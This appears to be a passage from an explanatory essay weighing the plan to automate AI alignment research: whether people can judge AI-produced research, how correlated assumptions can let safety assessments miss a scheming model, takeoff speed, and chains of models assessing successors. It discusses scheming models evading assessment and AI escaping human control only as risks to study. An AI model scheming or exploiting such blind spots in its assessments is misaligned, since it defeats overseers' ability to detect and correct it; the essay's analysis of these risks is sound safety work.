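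Leike replied to such worries that judging research is much easier than producing it. Carlsmith's essay helps show where this is true by distinguishing three kinds of research: work that improves a clear measurement, ordinary science, and conceptual research, where people have little to go on besides their own reasoning. People have a good record of judging the first two. In philosophy and in forecasting the distant future, his examples of the third, they agree much less and their progress is less clear. He also questions how much AI assistance can improve people's ability to judge research, and finds it hard to imagine ordinary online workers using it to evaluate new work in string theory.

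Leike's claim therefore holds for a large part of alignment research, and Wentworth's objection is strongest for the rest. Anthropic's researchers could still interpret the methods their agents found in 2026, but Anthropic warns that models' ideas could become much harder to verify over time. If that happens, Leike's claim could hold for less of the research.

Carlsmith's answer is to automate the checkable research first and use it to help people judge everything else. For example, agents could run thousands of experiments on how models generalize from tasks people can evaluate to tasks they can't, but people would still have to decide what the results imply. For this reason, Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, groups the design of benchmarks and measurements with conceptual work. Such design is often the hardest part of an empirical project, and he can easily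 imagine AI automating the rest of empirical research but not this part.

Bowkis and colleagues see a further problem in combining the results. Their version of the plan ends each round of research with an overall assessment of how likely the next model is to be scheming. Suppose ten studies all find that the model is safe, and each would have a 20% chance of missing a scheming model. If their errors were independent, the chance of all ten missing it would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, and there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false in a way that hides scheming, the chance is at least 10%. Studies by copies of one AI system are especially likely to share such assumptions. Reviewers may not notice the problem, because each study could be sound given its assumptions.

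Science usually corrects mistakes of this kind over time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, but later experiments and a new theory led the field to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers may not get a second attempt. If an assessment is too optimistic, the company may deploy a dangerous model before anyone discovers the error. Leike's comparison with peer review omits this difference, since a referee who accepts a bad paper does some harm, but other scientists can still find the mistake.

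### Whether there is enough time

The plan assumed a gradual takeoff, with enough time to use the first automated researchers before superintelligence arrived. So far, AI has taken over research in steps. Agents went from assisting with tasks to leading some of them within months, but people still set the direction. A doubling of the rate of progress is much smaller than the sudden jump that worried Leike's critics.

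The trend is less reassuring, because if progress that took two years now takes one, alignment researchers have half as much time to prepare for each gain in capability. According to Infobae, METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic warns in its stock market prospectus, as quoted by thezvi in *AI #193*, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". A prospectus has to mention risks that may never materialize, so this warning is not a forecast. Christiano went further and expected much faster gains within a year or two.

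Alignment research could keep up if it received a similar boost. By Anthropic's figures, about 6% of the company's compute for AI research and development went to safety in one week of July 2026, or about 12% if only AI-led work is counted. IT之家 reports Anthropic's caveat that these shares understate the effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. Even so, they are far from the equal split that Leike's argument about automation depends on. OpenAI writes that it "cannot assume" that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace.

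Companies could also make the takeoff more gradual on purpose. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that they adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone. A limit on pretraining loss alone would miss the abilities a model gains from reinforcement learning, which accounts for more and more of what models can do. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures. He wrote in December that, given the uncertainty about alignment, companies must avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight.

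Another difficulty is that slowing one model may do little to slow research as a whole. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons in August, the number of processors assigned to them fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers moved other models onto the freed processors, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

The assumption of a gradual takeoff was reasonable in 2023, and nothing has refuted it yet. By late 2026, though, a gradual takeoff looked more like something developers would have to bring about than something they could rely on.

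### Whether moderately superhuman models are enough

The plan also assumed that moderately superhuman models could solve alignment. This assumption is harder to judge, because current systems are superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others. They do best where a program or a proof can confirm the answer. To solve alignment, they would have to be just as good at the conceptual work that Carlsmith and Cotton-Barratt describe, and no published result shows that they are.

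Better models may acquire that ability. Carlsmith expects any AI that could escape human control to also be able to do alignment research as well as the best people, so the ability should exist at some point before control is lost. The problem would then be eliciting it safely, which returns to the original purpose of weak-to-strong training. He also allows that research at that level might not be enough, however much is done, even with help from more capable systems built along the way. In that case, people would have to avoid building superintelligence or find a way to enhance human researchers.

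Much depends on the capability gap between each system and its successor. In the version that Bowkis and colleagues describe, the first agent must not be scheming, and each agent helps to assess a successor only slightly more capable than itself. A moderately superhuman model may be able to do this even if it could never align a vastly more capable system directly. But faster progress widens the gap unless developers stop to assess new models more often. If a company keeps assessing its models every six months while its rate of progress doubles, each agent has to judge a successor twice as far ahead.
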